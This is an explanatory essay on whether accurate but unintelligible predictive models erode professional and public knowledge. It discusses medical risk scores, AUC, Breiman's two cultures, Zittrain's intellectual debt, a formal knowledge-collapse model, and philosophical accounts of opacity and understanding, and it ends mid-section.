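# Accurate but unintelligible models: whether they erode public and professional knowledge, and the case for keeping models intelligible

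## What it means for a model to be accurate but not intelligible

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns an estimate of something not yet known, such as whether a patient will survive or a borrower will repay. People used to write such rules themselves, or fit short equations that they could read. In machine learning, a computer searches a very large set of possible rules for one that matches past data. The resulting rule often predicts well, but it is also often too large and complex for anyone to follow, even the people who built it.

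Some scientists, lawyers and philosophers worry that if doctors, researchers and officials rely on accurate models whose answers nobody can explain, they may gradually lose the knowledge they used to hold and pass on. Others reply that a correct prediction is worth having even if the explanation comes later or not at all.

Predictive accuracy is how often or how closely a model's outputs match the truth on cases not used to build it. Intelligibility is how well a person can follow why the model gives those outputs, and a model is opaque to anyone who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Intelligibility therefore depends partly on the person. For example, a statistician can read a table of regression coefficients that means nothing to a patient.

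### A score on paper and a network of two million weights

NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), a clinical guideline for the health service in England, recommends a score called CURB65 for adults in hospital with pneumonia they caught elsewhere. The patient gets one point each for confusion, blood urea nitrogen above 7 mmol per litre, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and being 65 or older. A total of 0 or 1 means a risk of death below 3%, 2 means 3% to 15%, and 3 or more means above 15%.

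A woman of 72 who seems newly disoriented and breathes 32 times a minute, with normal urea and blood pressure, scores 3, which is high risk. Her son can check the sum and dispute the points that went into it. If he points out that she has been vague about dates for years, the doctor may remove the point for confusion, which moves her to the middle band. NICE expects such corrections, since it tells doctors to use the score together with clinical judgement.

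*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a network built by modifying the design behind chatbots. It takes a person's past diagnoses, the age at which each occurred, and the person's sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, and it outputs a rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. To do this, the network turns every item into a string of 120 numbers and passes these through 12 layers of arithmetic governed by 2.2 million adjustable numbers, called weights. No single weight stands for confusion or for age, so there is none the son could strike out.

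### How a computer fits a model, and why the result is a correlation

An algorithm sets those weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect training cases with known answers, then choose a family of functions and a loss, which measures how far a prediction falls from the truth. The algorithm then adjusts the weights repeatedly to reduce the loss on those cases.

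A model with one weight shows how training works. Suppose the rule is y = w × x, and the only training case has x = 2 and a true answer of 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x, or −16, so increasing w reduces the error. Raising w by a tenth of 16 gives w = 2.6, a prediction of 5.2 and a squared error of 0.64. A second step reduces the error to about 0.03. Training a network repeats this procedure over a great many cases, adjusting all the weights together. Researchers then test the network on cases they kept out of training, and if it does badly they change the settings and start over.

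The procedure aims only to reduce error, so any input that varies with the answer can help, whether or not it causes the answer. Delphi-2M, for example, was trained on data from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort whose records combine hospital files, family doctors' files and patients' own reports, with gaps that differ from person to person. Hospitals make 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses in those records, so the network predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people who have any other hospital record. Deleting a man's hospital file would lower his predicted risk without changing his health. Some of the difference in predicted rates may reflect real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues think that some of these associations are artefacts of how the cohort gathered its data. They warn against treating the network's patterns as causes that doctors could act on.

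CURB65 also contains no explanation of why older patients die more often. But a doctor can see that age is one of its items, and can give a physiological reason for including it or object to it.

### Measuring accuracy: the AUC

Much of the evidence about medical models comes as a single number, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists that this number is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. You can therefore compute an AUC by pairing each ill person with each healthy one and counting how often the ill person scores higher, with ties counted as half.

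Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three people who turn out to be ill, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three who turn out to be healthy. There are nine ways to pair an ill person with a healthy one.

| | Healthy, 0.6 | Healthy, 0.3 | Healthy, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, 0.9 | right order | right order | right order |
| Ill, 0.7 | right order | right order | right order |
| Ill, 0.4 | wrong order | right order | right order |

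Eight pairs out of nine are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.) Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Delphi-2M had an average AUC of about 0.76 across diagnoses. This means that when comparing two people of similar age and the same sex, only one of whom later developed the disease, it gave that person the higher risk roughly three times in four. For predictions ten years ahead, the average was 0.70. It did about as well as existing clinical scores for heart disease and dementia, but worse for diabetes than a single blood test, HbA1c. Calling an opaque model "accurate" can therefore mean just that it matches older tools, although in this case one network does so for a thousand diseases.

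The AUC also doesn't measure whether the risks a model states are correct. If all six scores in the table were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.89, but the model would give a sick person a 9% risk instead of 90%. *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 review of prediction models in cancer care, therefore recommends also checking whether stated risks match observed frequencies and whether decisions made with the model turn out better than decisions made without it. By its standard, a model with a high AUC that fails both of these checks is not ready for patients. None of the three checks measures whether anyone understands the model.

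### Explaining and predicting

Why would a model that predicts well not also be the one that describes the world correctly? Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives a statistical answer. Explanatory modelling, in Shmueli's terms, uses data to test a causal theory, so the fitted function should match the theory as closely as possible. Predictive modelling uses data to forecast new cases, and any function that forecasts well will do. The average squared error on a new case splits into three parts:

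expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter that no model can remove. Bias is the error that comes from having the wrong form of model, and variance is the error that comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. If the noise is 4, a model of the correct form has no bias, but it may have many quantities to estimate and so a variance of 5, for a total error of 9. A cruder model that leaves out a real cause might have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, for a total error of 7, and so predict better even though it is false. These figures are invented, but Shmueli proves that the case can arise. A good result on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a model has the mechanism right.

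Shmueli still considers prediction useful to science. A predictive model can show how predictable something is, and a theory that predicts it much less accurately probably leaves out something worth looking for.

The statistician Leo Breiman had argued over the same distinction nine years earlier. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes. Statisticians in the "data modeling" culture, 98% of the profession by Breiman's estimate, start by assuming how the box works, for instance that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They then estimate the weights and draw conclusions from them. Members of the "algorithmic modeling" culture, the other 2%, treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any function that reproduces its behaviour, and judge that function by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman, who had spent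 thirteen years as a consultant, sided with the 2%. He objected that the majority's conclusions describe the model's mechanism rather than nature's, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly.

Breiman still valued understanding. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and in his main example the opaque model seemed to be the more informative one. The data covered 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard readable method, got 17.4%, and its coefficients pointed to measurements 7 and 11 as the important ones. A random forest, which takes a vote among many randomly varied decision trees, got 12.3%. To find out which measurements the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled them one at a time and recorded how much the error rose.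 It rose most for measurements 12 and 17. Either of them alone gave an error of 14.3%, and using both was no improvement, because they rise and fall together.

This supports Breiman's argument, though the data set was small. Scrambling identified two good predictors but could not show which of them, if either, plays a part in the disease.

In a reply printed by the journal, Bradley Efron of Stanford objected that prediction alone is seldom enough. A post office can use any method that reads handwritten addresses, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis data also wanted to understand hepatitis. David Cox of Oxford, in another reply, agreed that black boxes may be best when the future resembles the data, as in flood forecasting over a few hours. But many questions are different, and Cox's example was what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used X-rays 10% less.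 The data don't cover that situation, so a forecast has to rest on some idea of the underlying process. Cox's reply seems more damaging than Efron's, since it identifies where a purely predictive model stops being useful even to someone who wants only predictions. The split has since softened. *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, a later commentary from Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, calls the boundary between the cultures very blurry.

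### Three sources of opacity

People who call a model a black box may be complaining about different things. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scores, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training in the people affected, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms at the scale they operate. The remedies differ, as a refused loan application shows.

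If the bank uses a points table as simple as CURB65 but keeps it secret, a law that compels disclosure solves the problem, because the applicant can then add up the points. But more disclosure would not help if the bank has already published its model and the model is an equation full of logarithms. The applicant would then need training in statistics or, more realistically, an adviser who has it.

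Finally, suppose the bank publishes every weight of a network the size of Delphi-2M. Reading them aloud at one a second would take more than 25 days. An engineer could reproduce each multiplication and still be unable to explain the decision to the applicant. A simpler model might help, as might interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned and how it computes. Real systems often combine all three sources, so a campaign for openness can succeed completely without improving the public's understanding.

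This last kind of opacity affects designers too. Stein and Raidl divide it into prediction opacity, where nobody knows which real-world patterns the finished function encodes, and learning opacity, where nobody fully understands how training arrived at that function. Small changes in the starting weights or the training data can lead to a different network, sometimes one of many that predict almost equally well (a Rashomon set, after a term of Breiman's). Stein and Raidl argue that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because this sensitivity is part of how networks learn. Their argument doesn't extend to prediction opacity, so a person might still come to know what a network does without knowing how training produced it.

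### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough that people can see how it reaches its predictions by reading the model itself. In the late 1970s Breiman studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about each case. He showed the tree to an assembly of the state's judges. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

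The judge had read the model correctly and checked it against experience, which is what an interpretable model is for. But the judge had also added a cause that was not in the tree, which showed only that cases in District N took longer, not that anyone was dragging their feet. A readable model makes it easy to supply a causal explanation, and that explanation can be wrong. Trees are also not always readable, since one with a million branches is as unreadable as a network.

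A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to account for an opaque model's output. Breiman's scrambling of the hepatitis measurements was an early case. Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and found that a run of digestive diagnoses had raised the network's estimate of one patient's pancreatic cancer risk 19-fold. Such an explanation can be useful, but it is a separate calculation, far shorter than the network's own, so someone has to establish that it reflects how the network reached its estimate. A CURB65 score of 3 doesn't need this check, because its explanation is the addition that produced it.

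### The links in the argument

The claim that opaque models erode public and professional knowledge is really several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Are opaque models needed for accuracy? To find out, researchers have to pit the best readable model against the best opaque one on the same data. Wherever the readable one keeps up, a hospital or a court could switch to it at little cost.
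2. Do people learn less from opaque models? The thing to measure is what they can do and explain once the model is gone, against people who had a readable model or none.
3. Does shared knowledge shrink? One doctor may lose a skill that colleagues and textbooks keep, so losses by individuals do not automatically add up to a loss for the profession, let alone the public.
4. Can people recover the knowledge? If a network has picked up a real regularity that nobody knew about, researchers might get it out in a form that a person can state, test and use without the machine.

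The strongest version of the worry holds only if the answer to the first three questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. Weaker versions can hold even if some of those answers differ. An unnecessary opaque model still does harm if people use it, and knowledge that researchers could recover stays lost if no one funds the work.

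## The argument that answers without explanations wear away shared knowledge

Doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody could explain. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism as unknown. Drug companies can find such drugs without a theory of how they work. They try a substance on mice, and if the mice get better without obvious harm, they try it on people.

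Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says such cases build up "intellectual debt", because people use an answer now and put off finding out why it is right. The explanation may come quickly, a century later, or never. Zittrain compares this to technical debt, which builds up when engineers patch software in a hurry and leave the proper repair for later. In 2012 a routine patch at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money, and the trouble lasted for days.

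Zittrain does not object in principle to using answers that nobody can yet explain, and thinks it would be absurd to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. His worry is that machine learning extends this practice from the drug industry to any field with enough data. It also matters that someone eventually finds the explanation. Once researchers knew how aspirin worked, they had new leads for designing better painkillers.

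### What the debt can cost

Someone who doesn't know why a method works can't easily tell when it will stop working. One image classifier with an excellent record labeled a slightly altered photograph of a cat as guacamole, and no one could have predicted the error from that record. Zittrain thinks a long run of correct answers makes this danger worse, because people come to rely on the system and lay off the human judges who might have caught the mistake.

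Trouble can also come from interactions between systems. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book about flies on Amazon for $1.7 million. Each day one seller set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. This is an awkward example for Zittrain, since both pricing rules were easy to understand. But because the rules were so simple, Eisen could work them out from a few days of prices, which would have been much harder if two neural networks had set the prices.

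Zittrain's last danger is to knowledge itself, and unlike these two, it arises even if the machines work perfectly. Companies hold much of the data that useful predictions need, and a company may be satisfied with an answer that has no theory behind it. If it also keeps the answer secret, the academics who would most like to explain it may never learn that it exists. Public funders who want quick answers can then push universities towards answers without theory too. Zittrain cites a protein-folding researcher who complained that the most prestigious journals favour very large data sets over new ideas.

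### Counting the combinations

Zittrain also claims that as the number of unexplained drugs grows, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions must grow exponentially. This is true if the tests must cover every combination of two or more drugs, since a set of n drugs contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 of them. If the tests need to cover only pairs, the number grows quadratically, as n(n − 1)/2.

| Drugs | Pairs | Groups of three | All combinations of two or more |
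|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

Doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which is fast but not exponential growth. If harmful interactions only ever involve two drugs, testing every pair is enough, and 190 tests is a large but feasible programme.

The last column matters when a group of drugs can be harmful even though every smaller group inside it is safe. Suppose the body clears drug A by two routes, drug B blocks one, and drug C blocks the other. A patient can safely take A with B or A with C, but a patient who takes all three can't clear A at all. If such cases can occur in groups of any size, testing smaller groups can't rule them out, and nobody can run a million trials.

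Real patients need something in between. A patient on five drugs is exposed to 26 combinations of two or more, and regulators can concentrate on those that people commonly take. But pharmacologists can skip testing most combinations because they know the drugs' mechanisms. Someone who knows the two routes can predict the harmful interaction between A, B and C without a trial, and can dismiss many other groups as harmless. So Zittrain's exponential claim is right for the worst case, and people who don't know how the parts work have no grounds for assuming anything better.

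### Keeping accounts

Zittrain's first remedy is a public balance sheet of the places where society relies on answers without theories, so that researchers know which explanations to prioritize. A model's recipe for a good pizza with peanut butter and banana can go unexplained indefinitely, but a model that makes health predictions belongs near the top of the list.

Since firms keep many important models secret, Zittrain also suggests mirroring or escrow. Once a data set or algorithm reached a certain level of public use, its owner would deposit a copy with academics or a third party. The precedent is patent law, which requires inventors to publish an invention to protect it.

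Escrow would deal with secrecy, the first of Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity. It would not make a network any easier to understand, although outsiders could at least run experiments on it. The balance sheet would need some way to measure the size of its entries, and Zittrain doesn't offer one.

### The case for doing without theory

Debt is a good metaphor only if there is something to repay and a reason to repay it. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in an essay called "The End of Theory" that there was no such reason. CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a scathing reply from a research centre at Princeton, identifies his main claim as being that very large data sets had made the scientific method obsolete. In that method, scientists build models in their heads and test them, and they are trained not to trust correlations. Yoder's *Wired drinks the Science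 2.0 kool-aid* (2008) quotes Anderson's line "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves" and recommends that people read Karl Popper.

Anderson's argument has some merit. A correlation in a small sample may be an accident, so a careful scientist wants a mechanism before believing it. With a hundred million cases, most such accidents disappear, and a company that only wants to know which advertisement people will click may never need the mechanism.

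But large data sets tend to have more variables as well as more cases, and extra variables create more chance correlations. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, so a coincidence with odds of one in a thousand should turn up about 500 times. Zittrain mentions the divorce rate in Maine, which has tracked margarine consumption almost perfectly. More data of the same kind also wouldn't answer David Cox's question about what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used fewer X-rays.

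Scientists also use theory before they have any data to analyse. In *What Good is a Theory?*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) replied to Anderson with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which would produce 10 petabytes of data a second but store only about 15 petabytes a year, equal to a second and a half of output. A device called the trigger selects which collisions to keep, and the physicists who design it need some idea of what an interesting collision looks like.

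David Weinberger questions whether there is always an explanation to find. In a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Weinberger imagines a model called DeepMetab that predicts how the human body responds to any mixture of causes. A pattern of veins in the retina might point to arthritis, but only when 50 other items in the health record have particular values, and those values might depend on each other. Nobody could teach that to a medical student as a rule. Weinberger suggests that this obscurity, which people usually tolerate for the sake of the predictions, may accurately reflect how things are, and that "the world is the real black box". On this view, physical laws are true but leave out most of what happens. For example, they give the time a dropped coin takes to land only if we ignore influences such as pigeons stirring the air.

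If Weinberger is right, some intellectual debts will be permanent. Zittrain takes this possibility seriously and finds it alarming, because people who connect many models they can't explain will build new things that only other machines can predict.

But an unreadable model is poor evidence that no short rule exists, because ordinary training doesn't look for one. A network trained on a million dropped coins would predict their landing times very well, but nobody would find the law of falling bodies written in its weights. Weinberger could still be right about metabolism. To find out, someone has to search for simpler rules and measure how much accuracy they lose.

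### Tested results against weak theories

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used some of the same drugs as Zittrain as examples but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century, and lithium for half a century, without knowing how they worked. Patients benefited because there was good evidence that the drugs were effective. London thinks this is normal in medicine and often better than the alternative, because medical theories have a bad record.

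An engineer can explain why a bridge stands because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors lack such complete knowledge, so a demand for explanations can lead them to choose a plausible story over a reliable result. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed that the theory was false. High doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A seemed sensible for preventing lung cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because the people taking them had more cancer and more deaths. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

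London concludes that regulators should approve each model for the particular tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy and brings no proven benefit.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that the comparison with drugs refutes only the case for a total ban on opaque systems, and that readable systems might still be better. They add that a doctor has to interpret a system's output and act on it before it can help a patient, and that experts tend to reject algorithms they find opaque, even ones with a good record. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more for patients, so Hatherley and colleagues turn the charge of lethal prejudice against people who always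 put accuracy first.

This is a fair correction to anyone who judges a model by its AUC, but it is weaker against London, who also asks for trials that compare patients' outcomes with and without the system. If doctors ignore a model because they can't follow it, such a trial will show no benefit. A 2025 review of the dispute, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, advises against black boxes that act on their own but does not object to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

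London seems to be right about how a doctor should treat the patient in the room. But Zittrain asks what the profession will know in thirty years, and a trial answers only part of that. It adds to shared knowledge by showing that a treatment works for certain people, but it doesn't show what to try when the treatment fails. The surgeons also deserve some credit. Their theory was wrong, but because they had stated it, other people could set up a trial and refute it.

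### A model of knowledge collapse

So far both sides have argued mostly from examples. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) express a related worry mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

They assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work, which the whole profession shares, and the facts about the particular patient. Working through a hard case improves both. The doctor gets an answer for this patient, and medicine gains a little general knowledge, perhaps through a published report. Only the answer rewards the doctor's effort, so the general knowledge is a by-product. If a machine gives good advice about the particular patient, the doctor has less reason to work through the case and so adds less to general knowledge. In the basic version of the model, the machine adds nothing to general knowledge to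 make up for this.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Call the precision of shared knowledge X, and the precision of what one person knows about one case Y. A judgement counts as right if it lands within one unit of the truth, and G is the chance of that. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance, and a precision of 4 gives 95%. In a simplified notation, a person who makes effort e receives

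payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

The product means that knowing the patient is worthless without knowing any medicine. (The full version allows general knowledge some value by itself.) The last term is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. What the person knows about the case has three sources:

Y = Y₀ + a·e + M

Here Y₀ is what the person knew at the start, a·e comes from effort, and M is the accuracy of the machine. The person works until a little more effort would cost more than it brings in. That gives

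e = (a × G(X) × g(Y))^ε, with ε = 1/(α − 1)

where g(Y) is how much a bit more precision would improve the chance of getting the case right. The expression in brackets is the reward for extra effort. It rises with shared knowledge and falls as the machine improves, because precision has diminishing returns. The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort. If the reward falls by 1%, effort falls by about ε per cent.

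Finally, shared knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and everyone's by-products renew it:

next X = 1 / (D + 1/(X + C))

C is the combined by-product of everyone's effort, and D is the drift, the variance that change adds each period. Suppose X, the precision of shared knowledge, is 4, C is 1 and D is 0.05. Learning raises the precision to 5, which is a variance of 1/5, or 0.2. Drift then raises the variance to 0.25, which brings the precision back to 4. Shared knowledge holds steady as long as people keep working as hard as before.

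The table shows what happens in this example in the very long run after a machine arrives, assuming that Y₀ is 1 and that one person's effort adds little to Y. All the figures are invented.

| Case judged right | Change in reward at first | Shared knowledge right, ε = 2 | Both right, ε = 2 | Shared knowledge right, ε = 6 | Both right, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no machine) | none | 95% | 65% | 95% | 65% |
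| 71% | −10% | 94% | 67% | 88% | 62% |
| 73% | −20% | 93% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

When ε is 2, the better machine cuts effort by 36% at first. Shared knowledge declines slightly, but decisions still improve. When ε is 6, the same machine cuts effort by 74%. Shared knowledge shrinks, which lowers the reward for effort and so shrinks shared knowledge further, until none is left. The machine still assesses each case as well as before, but nobody has the general knowledge needed to use its assessments.

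### When collapse happens

A small stock of shared knowledge dwindles to nothing if ε, the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward, is above 4. When a society has very little shared knowledge left, halving it cuts the effort needed to keep the remainder steady to a quarter, because a vague estimate loses little when the world changes. Halving it also reduces the reward for effort by a factor of √2, so the effort people choose falls by a factor of (√2)^ε. If ε is 4, that factor is four, which matches the fall in the effort needed. Above 4, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed, so the stock keeps shrinking.

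With an elasticity below 4, any stock of shared knowledge above zero recovers to a single healthy level, although that level falls as the machine improves. With an elasticity above 4, a society keeps most of its shared knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. Past a certain level of machine accuracy, every society loses it all, regardless of where it starts. Acemoglu and colleagues find that even when the elasticity is low, welfare rises with the machine's accuracy only up to a point and then falls.

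They conclude from this that a regulator should deliberately make the advice less accurate, adding noise to keep its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. If shared knowledge had already sunk too low, the regulator would first ban the advice temporarily. MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the ban in its summary as generally necessary, but the paper does not call for one where the stock of knowledge is still high.

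The recommended cap on accuracy leaves little margin for error. For very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/α times the accuracy at which collapse begins. This kind of collapse requires α to be below 1.25, so the cap is more than 80% of the collapse threshold. A regulator would need to know that threshold quite precisely.

### Objections to the model

Nobody knows where it is. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this their central complaint in a July appraisal, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. The result depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and lawsuits to avoid, so they may keep working things out themselves however good the machine gets. In other jobs effort may drop quickly.

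Kallel and El Louadi plan to measure elasticity as how strongly effort responds to the machine's accuracy, but the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward. Measuring the first would not by itself show whether the second is above 4.

Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and give AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as a counterexample. The assumption is plainly false for structural biology. However, Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where a machine adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi let the machine's contribution grow with its accuracy in their version, and shared knowledge can then rise. The two results differ because of this assumption about the machine's contribution,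 and the right choice probably varies by field.

Kallel and El Louadi also raise broader objections. The model has fixed categories of knowledge, so it can count the skills people lose but not the new ones AI creates. People have predicted mental decline since Socrates criticized writing, and they have usually been wrong. Kallel and El Louadi admit that this precedent has limits, because writing stores the results of reasoning, while AI systems do some of the reasoning. They also object to the cap on accuracy because no company wants to make its own product worse, and no country wants to be the only one that forces its companies to do so.

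They prefer the original paper's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better through professional bodies, universities and open archives. This always helps in the model, but how people pool knowledge may matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a separate model and find that replacing specialised local aggregators with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject.

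In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins disputes another of the model's assumptions, that people come in identical cohorts that never overlap. This means no older generation is still around when the young decide how hard to work. Robbins argues that including one would change the results about stability.

There is only partial evidence that something like this is happening. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fitted their own model to Wikipedia and found that additions by AI rose while human contributions declined. Both findings are consistent with people producing less shared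 knowledge as a by-product of their work. But programmers may be having the same discussions in private chats and company wikis, where nobody can count them. A better test would be whether the machines' advice gets worse in fields that rely on it heavily, which Kallel and El Louadi think the theory implies because the machines learn from what people know.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reaches a milder conclusion from a similar starting point. In Le's model, a correct answer is worth 1 and the work of finding it subtracts 0.3, so people who do their own research net 0.7. Asking an AI model subtracts nothing, so people switch to it as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. As they switch, they write less that is new, the next AI model learns from more outdated text, and its accuracy falls to exactly 70%. If 5% of facts change with each release, about 12%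 of the training text must still come from people who found things out for themselves. Knowledge survives, but people are no better off than before the AI model existed.

The two theories disagree about what happens when knowledge becomes scarce. In Le's theory, a bad AI model makes people's own research more attractive, so the system corrects itself. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, people need shared knowledge to make sense of what they find, so scarcity makes research less attractive. Le's theory seems right for a shop's opening hours, which anyone can check by going there. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory seems to fit better when doctors have to diagnose a rare disease whose pathology the profession has forgotten.

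### Readable machines could cause the same loss

The collapse model has no term for opacity and represents the machine only by M, its accuracy on the case in hand. In this model, if a hospital replaced an opaque network with an equally accurate readable score, the reward for effort and the loss of shared knowledge would stay the same. An opaque machine that left doctors working as hard as before would do no damage. Using the model to argue for intelligible machines therefore requires a further claim about how intelligibility affects people's effort or shared knowledge.

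One candidate is that users learn something from a readable machine. A doctor who adds up CURB65 scores every week will at least remember which five signs matter, and in the model that would count as a contribution to shared knowledge. Experiments are needed to test whether people learn more from readable machines.

Le's model suggests another candidate, the cost of checking. If people can check an answer for 0.05, and do their own research only when it turns out to be wrong, their average payoff rises from 0.70 to about 0.93, and the habit of checking sustains itself. This works as long as checking costs less than 0.21. So if a readable answer cost 0.05 to check and an opaque one 0.25, people would check only the readable one, and only that one would leave them better off. Those two costs are invented, and Le has not tested the benefit of checking on real users.

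## Whether scientists can understand the world through a model they cannot follow

Well before machine learning became common, scientists relied on calculations too long to check. In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called many computer simulations epistemically opaque, because people cannot inspect most of the steps between the starting conditions and the result. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, starts from Humphreys's later, stricter definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person, by nature, cannot know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe the result. By this definition, a large neural network is opaque even to its builders.

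Telescopes and microscopes took over some of the work of the eyes. Humphreys thinks computational methods go further and "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Scientists can usually translate what an instrument does into the terms of their own field. This is hard with a neural network, because it may represent one feature of the world across many nodes (the small units that do the arithmetic), with each node helping to represent many features. Humphreys thinks such systems could become a new kind of scientific authority, whose representations of nature people may be unable to interpret.

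### Three things a person might see in a computation

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which a small program that computes factorials can illustrate. Given 5, the program returns 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120.

- Algorithmic transparency means knowing the rule, which here is to multiply all the whole numbers up to the one entered.
- Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the rule. It might keep a running product (1, 2, 6, 24, 120), or it might treat the factorial of 5 as 5 times the factorial of 4 and work downwards.
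- Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, including the machine and the input. If somebody typed 6 by mistake, the rule and the code would both look fine, and only a record of the run would reveal the error.

Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a trained network lacks the first two kinds of transparency. The network learned its rule in training, so no programmer wrote it down. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but nobody can say how the weights carry out the rule. A laboratory can still keep a full record of each run. Creel thinks scientists need transparency to explain their results and to catch artefacts, patterns that come from the computation or the data rather than from nature.

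### Link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan makes the best-known argument on the other side in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which doesn't involve machine learning. Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated even if nobody wanted them to be. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays where it is if three of them match it, so it tolerates being in the minority. After enough moves, the board still separates into blocks of matching coins.

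People can learn from Schelling's checkerboard model without following each coin, whether a hand or a computer moves the coins. How much they learn about real segregation depends heavily on whether people move house for the reason the model assumes. When Schelling published the model, there was no evidence that they did, so it showed only how segregation could arise. Surveys many years later gave limited support to the idea that such preferences are an actual cause. If racist institutions had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have explained none of it.

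Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, which she calls "link uncertainty", rather than by opacity. She makes one exception, which is that people can hardly explain anything with a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks neural networks aren't that opaque, because their builders know how they trained them and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output.

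### A strong link and a weak one

Sullivan's example of a strong link is a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. The researchers who built it in 2017 reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already had plenty of evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, and they decide which moles to biopsy largely by looking. A doctor can therefore use the network to understand why a particular mole needs attention, even though nobody can follow its calculations. The link has limits because the researchers trained the network mainly on white skin.

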